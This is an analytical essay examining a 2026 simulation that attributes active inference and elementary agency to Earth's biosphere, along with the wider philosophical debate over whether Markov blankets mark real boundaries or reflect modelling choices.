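They call the last version their strongest evidence that the result could have failed. In it, biomass drifts at random, independently of the climate. Its correlation with radiation is close to zero, as it would be for any variable unconnected to the climate. In another control they hold biomass constant, so it can't track anything. Neither control distinguishes a biosphere that regulates the climate from one that only reacts to it.

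The version with a correlation of 0.742 does distinguish them. Biomass grows and shrinks with temperature but has no effect on carbon dioxide, so the internal state cannot influence the active state. Biomass acts only like a thermometer, yet most of the correlation remains. The drop from 0.742 to 0.001 comes entirely from cutting the influence of temperature on biomass.

Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that this version still yields a synchronisation map. They don't count it as active inference of the same kind because the slope of the map reverses, so that more biomass now indicates less radiation, and because the predictions are worse.

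The slope reverses because, without the carbon sinks that depend on life, more carbon dioxide stays in the air and the planet settles at 32 °C, above the best temperature for growth, 25 °C. Further warming then reduces biomass while still melting what little ice remains. The same happens when life merely stops speeding up weathering. The sign of the slope depends on whether the planet is above or below 25 °C. A synchronisation map only has to be a function, so it can decrease as well as increase, and reversing the slope loses no information.

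The lower correlation of 0.742 is also a weak reason to rule out tracking. The paper describes tracking in the two-latitude model as weaker but "still demonstrable", with correlations of 0.412 and 0.148, so 0.742 should count as tracking too. It is also higher than the 0.682 in the version where life still buries carbon, so the correlation does not fall steadily as life loses influence. Part of the decline may come from the warmer climate. At 32 °C there is almost no ice to melt, and noise makes up much more of the variation in radiation.

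Their one sound point here is that active inference involves acting as well as tracking, and a biosphere with no effect on carbon dioxide doesn't act on anything in this model. But that follows from the altered equations, without a synchronisation map. A correlation between inferred and actual radiation measures only the tracking.

### Recovery from sudden warming and cooling

The perturbation experiments come closer to testing regulation. Rubin and colleagues set the temperature to 320 K (47 °C) or 290 K (17 °C) at one point in the run, let the model continue, and averaged the response over 100 runs.

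After the sudden warming, biomass fell quickly and carbon dioxide declined. The temperature returned to normal in about 750 years, while carbon dioxide took more than 2,500. After the sudden cooling, the temperature recovered in about 500 years and carbon dioxide rose slightly. The paper interprets both results as the biosphere resisting the disturbance by changing the greenhouse effect.

The planet would have recovered almost as fast without any change in carbon dioxide. A warmer surface radiates more heat, and the model's heat capacity and rate of heat loss shrink any difference from the normal temperature to 37 per cent of its size in about 200 years. A planet that starts 27 degrees too warm is within about 0.6 degrees of normal after 750 years, a difference smaller than its usual random variation.

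Carbon dioxide adjusts far more slowly, over about 10,000 years. The model's equations imply that it falls by roughly 5 parts per million while the planet cools from 320 K, which lowers the temperature by less than a tenth of a degree.

Biomass also has the wrong effect after the warming. At 320 K it falls to less than half its normal level, which slows weathering and reduces burial, so the biosphere removes less carbon dioxide than it would if biomass had stayed at its normal level. Carbon dioxide still declines because heat speeds up weathering directly. After the cooling, the loss of biomass helps by leaving more carbon dioxide in the air, but the effect is again very small.

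The biosphere's "belief" also goes wrong at 320 K. The map associates low biomass with low radiation, so the inferred radiation drops sharply, while the actual radiation rises slightly as the last ice melts.

Rubin and colleagues don't report repeating these experiments with biomass disconnected from carbon dioxide. That comparison would show directly how much of the recovery is due to life.

### Regulation without life

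Over longer periods, the model does have a thermostat, the weathering of silicate rocks, which does not require life. Weathering removes carbon dioxide faster in a warm climate and lets carbon dioxide from volcanoes build up in a cold one. *Geographic range of plants drives long-term climate change* credits stabilising processes such as this one with preventing runaway climates.

Nielsen used the original model to test whether life improves on this thermostat, comparing a living planet with a lifeless one as the Sun brightens. Life made the planet about 13 degrees cooler, but each increase in sunlight warmed both planets by almost the same amount. The living planet also stayed between 0 and 50 °C over a narrower range of sunlight, from 98 to 125 per cent of today's, compared with 87 to 121 per cent for the lifeless one. Nielsen concluded that the model does not support biological stabilisation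 of the climate.

In one of Nielsen's runs, the planet begins warm and lifeless under the fainter Sun of 700 million years ago, and a small amount of biomass appears. It multiplies, speeding up weathering and drawing down carbon dioxide until, after about 175,000 years, the planet freezes over and all life dies. Rubin and colleagues mention that the original model points towards an explanation of an extreme glaciation "rather than climate stabilisation", but they don't discuss how this fits with their own conclusion.

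Their lower albedo doesn't change the comparison. With their values, a Sun 1 per cent brighter warms the planet by about 1.1 degrees with or without life. If carbon dioxide could not change, the lifeless planet would warm by about 1.3 degrees. Temperature regulation in this model is therefore weak and comes from rock weathering. Nielsen deliberately made weathering less sensitive to temperature than most researchers do, so a lifeless planet may regulate its temperature better than the one in the model.

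Other models give life a larger role. *Life as a greenhouse climate regulator through Earth's history* (Ditlevsen, 2010) modelled methane and oxygen as well as carbon dioxide, and found that life greatly widens the range of sunlight in which the Earth is habitable and makes temperature less sensitive to the Sun. However, it assumed for simplicity that the rate of weathering does not depend on temperature, which removes the non-living feedback that helps stabilise the climate. The model therefore shows that life could regulate the climate through greenhouse gases, but it can't show that life does this better than weathering does.

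An earlier paper, *A climatic thermostat making Earth habitable* (Ditlevsen, 2005), proposes a mechanism that does not require life. As Nielsen explains it, a frozen planet has almost no rain, so weathering nearly stops and volcanic carbon dioxide accumulates until the ice melts. Neither Nielsen's equations nor those of the 2026 simulation include this shutdown of weathering.

On the real Earth, the two kinds of regulation are hard to separate. *Speed of thermal adaptation of terrestrial vegetation alters Earth's long-term climate* reports that land with plants weathers up to ten times as fast as bare land, and *Atmospheric Evolution* (2017) says that life's involvement in weathering makes the purely chemical part hard to isolate. The thermostat is also limited because it needs movements of the Earth's crust to keep supplying fresh rock. According to *Biotic Control of Earth's Climate* (2025),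 abundant vegetation can also warm the planet by putting more water vapour into the air and darkening the land, even as it removes carbon dioxide.

A model in which life affects climate only by removing carbon dioxide therefore provides little evidence about whether the biosphere stabilises the Earth overall.

### Stated limits and responses

Rubin and colleagues call the model a "heuristic and exploratory tool" and a proof of concept. They note that it omits processes such as cloud dynamics, ocean circulation, feeding relationships among organisms and abrupt transitions. It also does not separate carbon dioxide in the ocean from carbon dioxide in the air. They say the result depends on the choice of partition and on how biomass and radiation interact, and that more comprehensive models should come next.

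They leave open whether the result extends to geological time, over which the continents and the pattern of weathering have changed greatly. They argue that long records may be unnecessary in principle, because a fairly short run is enough to estimate the synchronisation map of a system that often returns to its most likely states. This works for a model with fixed rules, but the real rules have changed, most obviously when plants spread over the land and accelerated weathering. A map estimated before that change would not hold after it.

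The paper seems to have drawn no published response by early December 2026, four months after it came out. The code is public, so other researchers could run the missing comparisons without building a new model.

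## Whether tracking and stability amount to agency

Rubin and colleagues define agency as the capacity to act autonomously to keep the planet's conditions within bounds, and they conclude that the Earth system may have an elementary form of it. Even if the partition were correct and biomass tracked sunlight perfectly, someone could still reject the last step of the argument, from a synchronisation map to words such as "infers", "predicts" and "acts", because two pendulums can also track each other, so tracking alone doesn't establish agency.

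### Pendulums and riverbanks

Kirchhoff and colleagues describe two pendulums that hang from a movable beam. Each pendulum shakes the beam slightly, the beam shakes the other pendulum, and eventually they swing in step. The beam serves as the Markov blanket. Once they are synchronised, the motion of either pendulum indicates the motion of the other, so under the theory, each can be described as inferring the other. Kirchhoff and colleagues call this mere active inference. They do not consider the pendulums autonomous, because a pendulum can't change its relation to its surroundings.

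In adaptive active inference, a system uses a model to predict the results of different possible actions and chooses one based on those predictions. Kirchhoff and colleagues give the example of an animal that cannot swim and is standing near a riverbank. It can't safely find out what the water is like by falling in, so it needs expectations about an action it has not taken.

Such a system minimises expected free energy. *Carving teleology at its joints* (Beni and Friston, 2024) describes this as expected cost minus expected information gain, where the cost is the surprise of the sensory states that an action would produce.

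The lizard from the earlier example can illustrate this. Its surprise is 0.22 when its skin is warm and 1.61 when its skin is cold. It can go to a familiar rock, where its skin is warm 70 per cent of the time and it has nothing left to learn, or try a new rock, which is equally likely to be sunny (warm skin 90 per cent of the time) or shaded (40 per cent).

| Choice | Expected cost | Expected information gain | Expected free energy |
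|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar rock | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| New rock | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.56 |

The lizard tries the new rock, although it is slightly more likely to be cold there, because how warm its skin feels will give it some evidence about whether the rock is sunny. To choose, it has to compare two possible futures, at least one of which will never happen.

Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, give a simulated bacterium as an example of adaptive active inference. It chooses between running straight ahead and tumbling into a new direction, and it tumbles when it expects to gain more from learning than from moving on. The same behaviour in a real bacterium wouldn't prove that it compares expected gains, since a simple rule of tumbling more often when food becomes scarcer also leads it towards food. In the simulation, anyone can check that the comparison takes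 place because it is written into the program.

### Which kind the planetary model shows

The 2026 planetary model includes no such comparison. The biosphere in its equations has no alternative actions and no estimate of future temperatures, so the model shows at most mere active inference.

By the standard of Kirchhoff and colleagues, this biosphere is not autonomous, although Rubin and colleagues include autonomy in their definition of agency. Beni and Friston make a similar distinction, reserving human-like agency for systems that can model the results of their possible actions. They write that people can have goals "but the weather cannot", and they class a cooling cup of tea and natural selection with the weather. Friston co-authored all three works, so this standard comes from within the theory.

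Rubin and colleagues could reply that by "elementary" agency they mean mere active inference. Their claim would then be consistent, but it would not set the biosphere apart from much simpler things. Kiverstein and colleagues note that researchers have applied the free energy principle to pebbles and to Watt governors, which use spinning weights to regulate the speed of a steam engine.

Rubin and colleagues also argue that their result goes beyond synchronisation because the map estimates the uncertainty in sunlight as well as its most likely value. However, an observer could also fit an average and a spread to the pendulums or a thermometer.

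A more technical defence uses Beni and Friston's claim that a system comes to model its own actions when its active states do not directly influence its internal ones, so that it has to infer what it is doing. The planetary model meets this condition, because carbon dioxide does not appear in the biomass equation. But Beni and Friston also require the system's own dynamics to be very precise, with almost no random fluctuation, and the simulated biomass fluctuates mainly because of its random term.

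### What anticipation would look like

One test would be to make the simulated Sun dim at regular intervals and then skip one dimming. A biosphere that anticipated the dimmings, rather than only reacting to them, would begin to change its effect on carbon dioxide before each one was due, including the skipped one. The present model would fail this test because its equations include no way to keep time. Rubin and colleagues list slime moulds and the trees of the Amazon among living things that behave predictively, but this is not evidence that the planet does.

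Evidence of planetary anticipation would have to include a response that the interests of individual organisms don't explain, so good timing alone would not be enough. Many trees drop their leaves before winter because selection favoured trees that responded to shorter days. A planet covered with such trees would change its carbon uptake ahead of the cold without having any model of its own.

Evidence of choice would be more convincing still. Suppose a biosphere could cool the planet by growing more reflective plants or by burying more carbon. Both methods work equally well at first, but one causes overheating or freezing a thousand years later. If the biosphere consistently took the safer option, including in situations no earlier biosphere had faced, simple feedback would be a poor explanation.

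### Which side does the inferring

Another difficulty for mere active inference is that a Markov blanket doesn't determine which side is the inside. The independence condition stays the same if the internal and external states are swapped. The synchronisation map in the 2026 model is a straight line with a nonzero slope, so it can be read in either direction. Correlation is also symmetric, so if biomass tracks sunlight with a correlation of 0.882, sunlight tracks biomass equally well. This isn't a problem for the pendulums, since Kirchhoff and colleagues accept that each infers the other, but few people would say that the sunlight reaching the ground has beliefs about plants.

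The best reply is that other features of the theory break the symmetry. Life senses and acts, and it keeps itself going, whereas sunlight does neither. The part about sensing and acting is easy to test by swapping the two sides of the 2026 partition:

| Variable | Published role | Role after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Biomass | internal | external |
| Net solar radiation | external | internal |
| Temperature | sensory | active |
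| Carbon dioxide | active | sensory |

All four equations still satisfy Friston's rules. Radiation now "senses" life through carbon dioxide and "acts" on it through temperature. The sensory and active roles depend on which side the researcher has already called internal, so they can't determine which side is the agent.

If persistence means having a steady state, it doesn't distinguish biomass from radiation either. In the simulation, both stay within a narrow range and return to it after a disturbance.

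A stricter idea of persistence separates biomass from radiation. Without noise, biomass in the model falls to zero if the temperature stays below 0 °C or above 50 °C, whereas no condition would end radiation. This is close to the usual reason for regarding organisms, but not sunlight, as possible agents, which is that organisms can die. But the difference comes from the biology in the growth equation, and neither the blanket nor the synchronisation map depends on it. Noise also makes the difference less clear, because the random term is equally strong at any level of biomass and could restart life after biomass has reached zero.

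Even this difference doesn't show that life survives because it tracks sunlight. Sowinski, Ghoshal and Frank (2024), in *Exo-Daisy World*, used a theory that directly addresses whether it does. They simulated Daisyworld with a flickering star and four variables: black daisies, white daisies, temperature and starlight. Of the 14 ways to divide these variables into an agent and an environment, they chose the one with the daisies as the agent because it fits the Gaia hypothesis. They defined viability as the share of the habitable area that daisies cover.

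In this theory, information matters to an agent if scrambling it lowers the agent's viability. An earlier study of foraging found that some of the correlation between a simulated forager and its surroundings could disappear without measurably affecting survival. Sowinski and colleagues skipped the scrambling step in their study because testing every possible intervention would take too much computing. They found that the correlation between daisies and environment grows as the star brightens, but they did not test whether the daisies benefit from it.

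Rubin and colleagues could run the scrambling test on their model by letting biomass respond to the temperatures of a different run. Biomass should then stop correlating with the sunlight in its own run, but its average level should hardly change, because the temperatures from the other run have the same average and spread. Carbon dioxide responds to biomass over thousands of years, so it depends mainly on the average biomass. Life would probably do about as well as before, which would mean it doesn't need the tracking.

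### Other explanations of a stable climate

Several processes that do not involve inference could explain a stable climate. The simplest is negative feedback, in which a change sets off effects that oppose it, as in a thermostat. Rubin and colleagues' own mechanism is of this kind, a "restoring loop" in which biomass responds to the climate and alters carbon dioxide. They also say that predicting a disturbance generally takes far fewer resources than correcting it afterwards. Anticipation would therefore be useful to a planet, but this is not evidence that a planet anticipates anything.

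The good regulator theorem does not establish that regulation requires inference. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, two cybernetics researchers, published it in 1970 in a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Kirchhoff and colleagues cite it to support their view that organisms become models of their surroundings. But Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that Conant and Ashby proved less than their title states. The original theorem applies only to regulators that are not unnecessarily complex, so a more complicated one could regulate well without being a model.

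Virgo and colleagues prove a new theorem that covers every good regulator, for systems that change in steps and without randomness. Applied to a planet, it would work like this:

1. An observer divides the system into an agent and an environment, here life and climate, and chooses which states count as good, such as those with a temperature between 0 and 50 °C.
2. The agent is a good regulator if there is some collection of good states that the whole system never leaves once it is in it.
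3. The observer can then interpret each state of the agent as a belief about which states the environment might be in, and these beliefs change consistently with what the agent senses.

The belief that Virgo and colleagues' theorem lets an observer attribute to a biosphere can be trivial. If rock weathering alone kept the temperature between 10 and 30 °C, the same range of temperatures would be possible at every level of biomass, so the biosphere's "belief" would never change. Life would still count as a good regulator, although it contributed nothing. The definitions are also essentially the same for agent and environment, so the observer has to choose which is which. Virgo and colleagues accept this and describe beliefs and goals as part of a stance that an observer takes towards a system.

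Another explanation is selection by survival alone, in which only stable arrangements of life and climate last. Rubin and colleagues suggest that active inference can be read as this kind of selection. But selection by survival requires only that arrangements change and that unstable ones end, so it can happen without an internal state that carries information about sunlight.

Ecosystem learning models give a community a kind of memory. Daniel Power, Richard Watson and colleagues modelled species whose effects on one another evolve. When two species are often abundant together, selection on each of them tends to make their relationship more favourable, much as the connection between two units in a simple neural network strengthens when both are active. The community can then return to an earlier composition from a small remnant of it, without any selection among whole communities. Rubin and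 colleagues say that this work seems to overlap with active inference. The learning models are more specific, however, because in them the memory is stored in the interactions between species and forms through selection on each species.

The explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | What researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Negative feedback | responses that begin only after conditions have changed |
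| Selection by survival alone | more collapses early on, and longer-lasting arrangements later |
| Ecosystem learning | better recovery of compositions that the community has often had before |
| Mere active inference | internal states that indicate external ones |
| Adaptive active inference | responses to expected changes, and actions that gain information at a short-term cost |

Mere active inference makes no prediction that would distinguish it from negative feedback, because negative feedback also makes internal states indicate external ones. Adaptive active inference does make distinctive predictions, but nobody appears to have tested them on an ecosystem or the biosphere.

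### A brightening Sun and a changing biosphere

A synchronisation map estimated from long-run probabilities is reliable only while those probabilities hold. The Sun is brightening, but slowly enough that it is reasonable to treat it as constant over the 100,000 years of record that Rubin and colleagues analysed from each run. They expect the solar constant to rise from 1,370 to at least 1,576 watts per square metre over the next 1.5 billion years. At that rate, it rises by about 0.014 watts per square metre in 100,000 years.

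These probabilities are harder to estimate for the real climate. Over roughly the past million years, ice sheets have grown and shrunk in cycles of about 100,000 years, so a record would have to span many cycles to give reliable probabilities. But earlier cycles lasted about 41,000 years, so a record that long would soon reach back to a time when the probabilities were different.

Extreme glaciations are even harder to include. The planet froze over at least twice between about 720 and 635 million years ago. A steady state that covered both frozen and unfrozen conditions would need a fixed long-run share of time for each, and there have been too few freezes to estimate those shares.

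Rubin and colleagues describe the climate's stability using the biologist Conrad Waddington's term "homeorhesis", a tendency to return to a characteristic path, and they treat this as equivalent to a steady state. But a system can return to a path along which its state keeps changing. A child who recovers normal growth after an illness, for example, returns to a path of increasing height, so the probability of any particular height is not constant. The two ideas agree only if the path changes so slowly that each stretch of it looks steady. A path-based blanket provides independence without a steady state, but this doesn't remove the difficulty, because Rubin and colleagues' map still requires one.

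The rise of oxygen is a different kind of change. About 2.4 billion years ago, oxygen from photosynthetic microbes began to build up in the air. It poisoned many existing organisms and later made animals possible. Life had changed which organisms could exist, so a model with the variables of the earlier biosphere could not have represented much of what followed.

Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022), in *Laying down a forking path*, argue that changes of this kind are typical of life. They belong to the enactive school, which holds that living things and their surroundings shape each other through a shared history. An organism in danger may move to another state within a fixed set, but it may also change the rules that govern its behaviour, form or break links with other systems, or acquire new variables, as in metamorphosis, symbiosis and the learning of a skill. A steady state requires rules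 that stay the same, so Di Paolo and colleagues conclude that the theory, as it stood, is incompatible with theirs. They do not claim to have proved that no future version could succeed.

Kiverstein and colleagues agree that adaptation involves such transitions, but reply that systems with adaptive active inference can undergo them. These systems explore, which temporarily raises their free energy, and they are metastable, meaning that they move among several patterns of behaviour without settling permanently into any of them. Kiverstein and colleagues also reply that a steady state is an idealisation, like many in science, so a real system can depart from it for a while and still fit the model on average.

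Metastability explains how a system can keep moving among patterns that are already possible, but not how new ones arise. Di Paolo and colleagues had considered a similar reply, that a whole lifetime might be one steady state made up of smaller ones. They answered that this would make every activity statistically routine and could not account for learning a new skill, such as driving. The appeal to idealisation is reasonable, but the period it covers and the error it introduces need to be stated. Kiverstein and colleagues say the formal models needed to support their case have not yet been built.

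### A burned forest

Succession, the gradual replacement of some species by others after a disturbance, shows where each side is right. Suppose fire clears a northern forest. Herbs cover the ground first, birches grow up and shade them, and spruces eventually replace the birches. A single recovery has no steady state, because the chance of finding a mature spruce is close to zero after five years and high after two centuries.

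Over a longer period, the probability that a stand of trees is a given age can stay constant. If each stand has a 1 per cent chance of burning every year, it will spend about 10 per cent of its time in the first ten years after a fire and about 37 per cent more than a century after one. In a large landscape with many stands, about the same percentages of the land will be in those age ranges. Defenders of the free energy principle can therefore accommodate succession, because the probabilities stay the same while the forest keeps changing.

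Suppose a grass from another continent arrives. It dries out early in summer, burns easily and recovers before the birch seedlings can establish themselves. Fires become more frequent, and some stands never return to forest. A modeller could add a variable for the grass and look for a new steady state, but only after learning that the grass matters. Nobody can list in advance every species that might arrive or evolve, so Di Paolo and colleagues' objection applies.

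Recovery is not evidence that a forest is an agent either, even when the forest seems to have prepared for the damage. Some pines keep their seeds in cones sealed with resin, which melts in a fire and releases the seeds onto cleared ground. Pines with these cones left more offspring where fires were common, which explains the cones without assuming that the forest as a whole predicted anything.

Ecologists could test the steady-state assumption with existing records of burned land. They would use older fires to estimate how often each type of vegetation replaces another, then check whether those rates predict recovery after more recent fires. If the rates have changed, a synchronisation map estimated from the older recoveries could be wrong for today's forest.

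## Whether the blankets are real boundaries or modelling choices

In every example so far, someone had to choose the variables before looking for a blanket, and a different choice could have produced a different blanket. Jelle Bruineberg, Krzysztof Dołęga, Joe Dewhurst and Manuel Baltieri base their criticism on this point in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, arguing that the mathematics of blankets cannot by itself establish where an organism, a mind or a planet ends. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article in 2022 with 35 commentaries, several by leading proponents of the theory, and a response from Bruineberg and his colleagues.

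### How a tool became a boundary

Bruineberg and colleagues compare Pearl's blankets to the contour lines on a map, which help the reader but don't correspond to things in the landscape as rivers do. They say that Friston and others came to treat blankets as if they were rivers. In 2018, for example, Micah Allen and Friston wrote that a boundary "can be described as a Markov blanket", which makes the blanket a description. On the next page they wrote that a system's existence depends on conserving its boundary, "known technically as a Markov blanket", which makes the blanket the boundary itself. Other articles say that a blanket "induces" conditional independence, but a blanket consists of that independence, so it can't cause it. In a cell, the membrane causes it by stopping most molecules from passing.

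Friston's 2013 simulation of 128 molecules shows how much a Markov blanket depends on the researcher's choices. Friston set the number of internal molecules at eight and chose the eight with the strongest connections. He counted only electrochemical influences, although the molecules also pushed and pulled one another. Because the electrochemical influences had a short range, the molecules around these eight were bound to look like a membrane. Friston and others later conceded in an article on the brain, which Bruineberg and colleagues quote, that "There is no pretense that there is any unique particular partition."

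The critics also distinguish two research programmes. In "inference with a model", an organism has a model of its surroundings and uses it much as a scientist would. For example, a neuroscientist might record people's eye movements and brain activity to work out which model of a scene best explains where they look. In "inference within a model", a researcher represents the organism and its surroundings in one network, looks for a boundary in it, and describes one side as inferring the other.

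The planetary work belongs to the second programme. Rubin and colleagues wrote equations for life and climate, assigned the four roles and interpreted biomass as a belief. Nobody has found a stored model of sunlight in the biosphere. The success of Bayesian models of perception doesn't support their partition, because research on perception takes a person's boundary for granted.

### The knee-jerk reflex

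When a doctor taps the tendon below a patient's kneecap with a small hammer, neurons in the spinal cord fire and the leg kicks. The patient can also kick on purpose, and another person can move the leg by kicking it. Bruineberg and colleagues draw these possibilities as a diagram:

doctor's intention → hammer → spinal neurons ← motor command ← patient's intention

spinal neurons → leg movement ← outside kick

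If the motor command from the brain is the internal state, its blanket contains its parent (the patient's intention), its child (the spinal neurons) and its co-parent (the doctor's hammer). The hammer is then part of the patient's boundary. If the spinal neurons are the internal state instead, the patient's intention is an external state.

An obvious objection is that the diagram leaves out several steps. The hammer stretches the tendon, and a sensory nerve then carries a signal to the spinal cord. Adding those steps changes the blanket:

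| Diagram | Internal state | Markov blanket |
|---|---|---|
| Original | motor command | patient's intention, spinal neurons, hammer |
| Original | spinal neurons | motor command, hammer, leg movement, outside kick |
| With tendon and nerve signal | motor command | patient's intention, spinal neurons, nerve signal |
| With chemical release at the nerve's end as well | motor command | patient's intention, spinal neurons, chemical release |

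The first blanket does not work in the third diagram. Suppose that a hammer blow produces a nerve signal nine times in ten and that the brain, given the patient's intention, sends a motor command one time in ten. If the hammer has struck and the spinal neurons have fired, the chance that the brain sent a command is 11 per cent. If a recording then shows that the nerve carried no signal, the chance rises to 100 per cent, because only a command could then have made the neurons fire. The nerve therefore carries information about the motor command that the hammer and the spinal neurons do not.

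The philosopher Michael Anderson had already pointed out that this process has no natural end, because there is always a cause closer to the brain, down to the chemicals at the nearest synapse or the ions at the last gate.

Spiegel, in *Good theoretical debate, but insufficient proof of concept* (2022), objects that Bruineberg and colleagues' diagram does not reflect clinical knowledge of the reflex, so it should not count against Friston's blankets. Bruineberg and colleagues accept Spiegel's alternative as more correct, but reply that the experimenter still chooses the internal states. The hammer is the weaker part of their example, since a better diagram removes it. Their stronger point is that drawing the better diagram requires knowledge of anatomy, which the definition of a blanket doesn't provide.

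### Three attitudes to a blanket

Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish three attitudes that a researcher could take. For a lake, they would be:

| Attitude | Status of the lake's blanket |
|---|---|
| Literalism | The lake and its surroundings really are a network of variables, and the blanket is part of it. |
| Realism | The blanket is part of a model, but it corresponds to a real boundary. |
| Instrumentalism | The blanket is useful for predicting the lake and need not correspond to anything. |

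Literalism requires a separate philosophical argument that the world is made of mathematical structure, while realism requires a reason to trust one model over its rivals. Scientists usually compare models by their simplicity and their fit to the data, but the result depends on which data they collected. For example, brain scans that average over small blocks of tissue cannot reveal a boundary between two neurons. If scientists can justify a model by its simplicity and fit, it is unclear what the blanket adds.

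Some realists reply that the real boundaries are those of systems that minimise free energy. Bruineberg and colleagues answer that this description fits far too many things. Their examples include the Watt governor and the planetary partition in *Future climates*, and they doubt that many people would call a governor or a planet a cognitive system.

Instrumentalism avoids these difficulties but gives up the most interesting claim, that the Earth really is an agent. An instrumentalist can still say it is useful to model the Earth as an agent, but would then have to show that the model predicts something an ordinary climate model doesn't.

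Raja, Valluri and colleagues made a related objection in *The Markov blanket trick* (2021). Bayesian inference is a method for drawing conclusions from data with a model. In their view, the free energy principle uses blankets to extend this method to everything, because any correlation across a thing's blanket can count as inference. They call this a trick because the extension comes from the formalism, not from any discovery about the things it covers. They also argue that active inference presupposes successful perception and action instead of explaining them.

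Ramstead replied in *One person's modus ponens*. The title refers to a saying among philosophers that an argument which persuades one person of its conclusion may persuade another that a premise is false. Raja and colleagues see the free energy principle's enormous scope as a sign that something has gone wrong, while its proponents see that scope as the purpose of the theory. The reply also discusses the mathematical work on weak blankets. These would give the formalism something real to describe, but a large system would have many of them, and the mathematics wouldn't identify one as the edge of the biosphere.

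### Disagreement among proponents

In *The empire strikes back*, Ramstead (2021) argues that Pearl and Friston blankets are one construct in two mathematical settings, static inference and systems that change randomly over time. He adds that the critics neglected an instrumentalist reading of the theory that is both available and informative. Bruineberg and colleagues respond that Friston's version requires sparse coupling as well as conditional independence. In many processes the past affects the future only through the present, so the present is a Pearl blanket between them, but Friston has written that his theory does not use this kind of blanket.

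The critics are right that Pearl blankets and Friston blankets are defined differently, but this doesn't settle whether Friston blankets are real, because people can use a demanding definition as a modelling tool too. The critics' own view on this has shifted. In the abstract of their 2020 preprint, they called Pearl blankets "instrumental" and Friston blankets "realist", but in their 2022 response they say that an instrumentalist can use Friston blankets and a realist can use Pearl blankets.

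This clarification was a reply to Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022). *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* proposes a continuum from blankets as tools to blankets as real boundaries. Bruineberg and colleagues are sympathetic to this view. It suits ecology, where researchers may first draw a boundary because it helps organise measurements, then gain confidence in it as it passes tests.

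Mel Andrews (2022) defends the theory's users in *Making reification concrete*. Scientific modelling often resembles a game of pretend, and Andrews sees no harm in treating a developing organism as a statistical model if everyone remembers that it is a pretence. The mistake would be to let the pretence mislead us about what causes what. Andrews reads most of the literature as exploring ideas in this way, not as claiming facts. But in 2019, Ramstead and three co-authors, including Friston, wrote that their claims about the boundaries of cognitive systems "are ontological", meaning that they concern what exists.

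Researchers who have partitioned the planet with Markov blankets also disagree about whether the boundaries are real, so they could interpret the same diagram differently. Bruineberg and colleagues count Inês Hipólito, who co-wrote *Resurrecting Gaia*, among the instrumentalists. In his commentary, Friston, who worked on the 2020 and 2026 partitions, answered "Yes" to the question of whether the theory uses blankets in an ontological sense. He also accepted that there are many ways of "carving nature at its joints".

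### Realism without literalism

Julian Kiverstein and Michael Kirchhoff defend the realist view that a model with Markov blankets can accurately represent a real system even if the blankets are not physical objects. They accuse the critics of a "literalist fallacy", the assumption that realists must believe blankets are physical objects. Kiefer and Hohwy also give a realist reply in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*. Bruineberg and colleagues accept that such a position is possible, but ask for a stable, non-arbitrary correspondence between the model and the world. They say that proponents have applied the formalism only to simplified models that assume this correspondence.

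Wanja Wiese (2022), in *Does the metaphysical dog wag its formal tail?*, points out that many theories of the mind assume a boundary between a system and its environment without deriving it. In Wiese's view, the theory's main contribution to philosophy is the idea that internal states can represent probabilities of external ones, so it may take the boundary from elsewhere. This is a good defence for a person, because anatomy supplies a boundary. Da Costa introduces blankets using the examples of the cell membrane and the receptors and muscles that surround the nervous system, all of which biologists had identified without blankets. The biosphere has no such boundary, at least none that separates living things from the sunlight they absorb.

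One commentator replied that we should not expect a general theory of agents to provide a single boundary, and that relying on additional assumptions is neither arbitrary nor a reason to suspect instrumentalism. Andy Clark goes further and treats changeable boundaries as part of what makes minds like ours distinctive. He says a blanket indicates "some kind of boundary", but it can shift over time, and one creature can have several at once.

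Clark's best-known example, from an earlier paper with David Chalmers, is Otto, who has mild Alzheimer's disease and relies on a notebook to remember things. Clark counts the notebook as part of Otto's mind if Otto always carries it and trusts its contents. Someone asking about Otto's digestion would instead draw the boundary at his body.

*Who tailors the blanket?* (Suzuki, Miyahara and Miyazono, 2022) uses Otto to criticise Friston's account. Otto has to learn to use the notebook and build the habit of consulting it, just as a cell has to keep making its membrane. But in Friston's theory a blanket has to exist before active inference can begin, so active inference does not explain how the boundary arose. Otto's case supports Clark's claim that a system can have more than one boundary, but it also suggests that a real boundary is one the system produces. By that criterion, the atmosphere,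 much of which life has produced, is a better candidate for a real boundary of the biosphere than temperature or incoming sunlight, which life did not produce.

### Purpose and arbitrariness

Realism allows an ecosystem to have several boundaries, as long as the facts determine whether each one is correct. Suppose one ecologist studies algal blooms in a lake and another studies disease in its geese. The first might draw the boundary around the catchment, the land that drains into the lake, because fertiliser from the fields feeds the algae. The second would include other wetlands that the geese visit. Their boundaries depend on their purposes, but each can still be wrong. If much of the phosphorus feeding the algae arrives as dust from outside the catchment, the first ecologist's boundary is in the wrong place.

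A choice is arbitrary if neither the question nor the evidence favours it over the alternatives. Friston's decision to count exactly eight molecules as internal is nearly arbitrary in this sense. Bruineberg and colleagues note that someone could find conditional independence around an arbitrary fifth of a cell by adjusting the threshold for what counts as an influence. They show convincingly that blankets depend on a modeller's purposes and measurements. This dependence doesn't make every blanket arbitrary, because once the variables are fixed, whether two of them are independent given the others is a fact about the world.

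For organisms, evolution offers a purpose for drawing boundaries that doesn't come from the modeller. Veit and Browning (2022) argue in *Life, mind, agency* that the boundaries that matter are those that contribute to survival and reproduction, and that the free energy principle fails to identify them. A biologist could use this standard to choose a bird's skin as its boundary over an arbitrary surface inside its body. The biosphere doesn't reproduce, so the purpose behind a planetary blanket has to come from the researcher, unless selection by survival alone can supply one.

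Later work makes some of this dependence explicit. In their 2025 paper on detecting moving blankets, Beck and Ramstead define an object's type by the statistics of its boundary's history. Two objects are the same type if replacing the inside of one with that of the other would leave those statistics unchanged. By this definition, two lakes with different species are the same type if they exchange water, heat and nutrients with their surroundings in the same way. They could become different types in a warmer climate if one set of species copes better. Beck and Ramstead acknowledge that their definition is specific to an environment. But in any given environment the lakes either match or don't, so an object's type can depend on its surroundings without being arbitrary.

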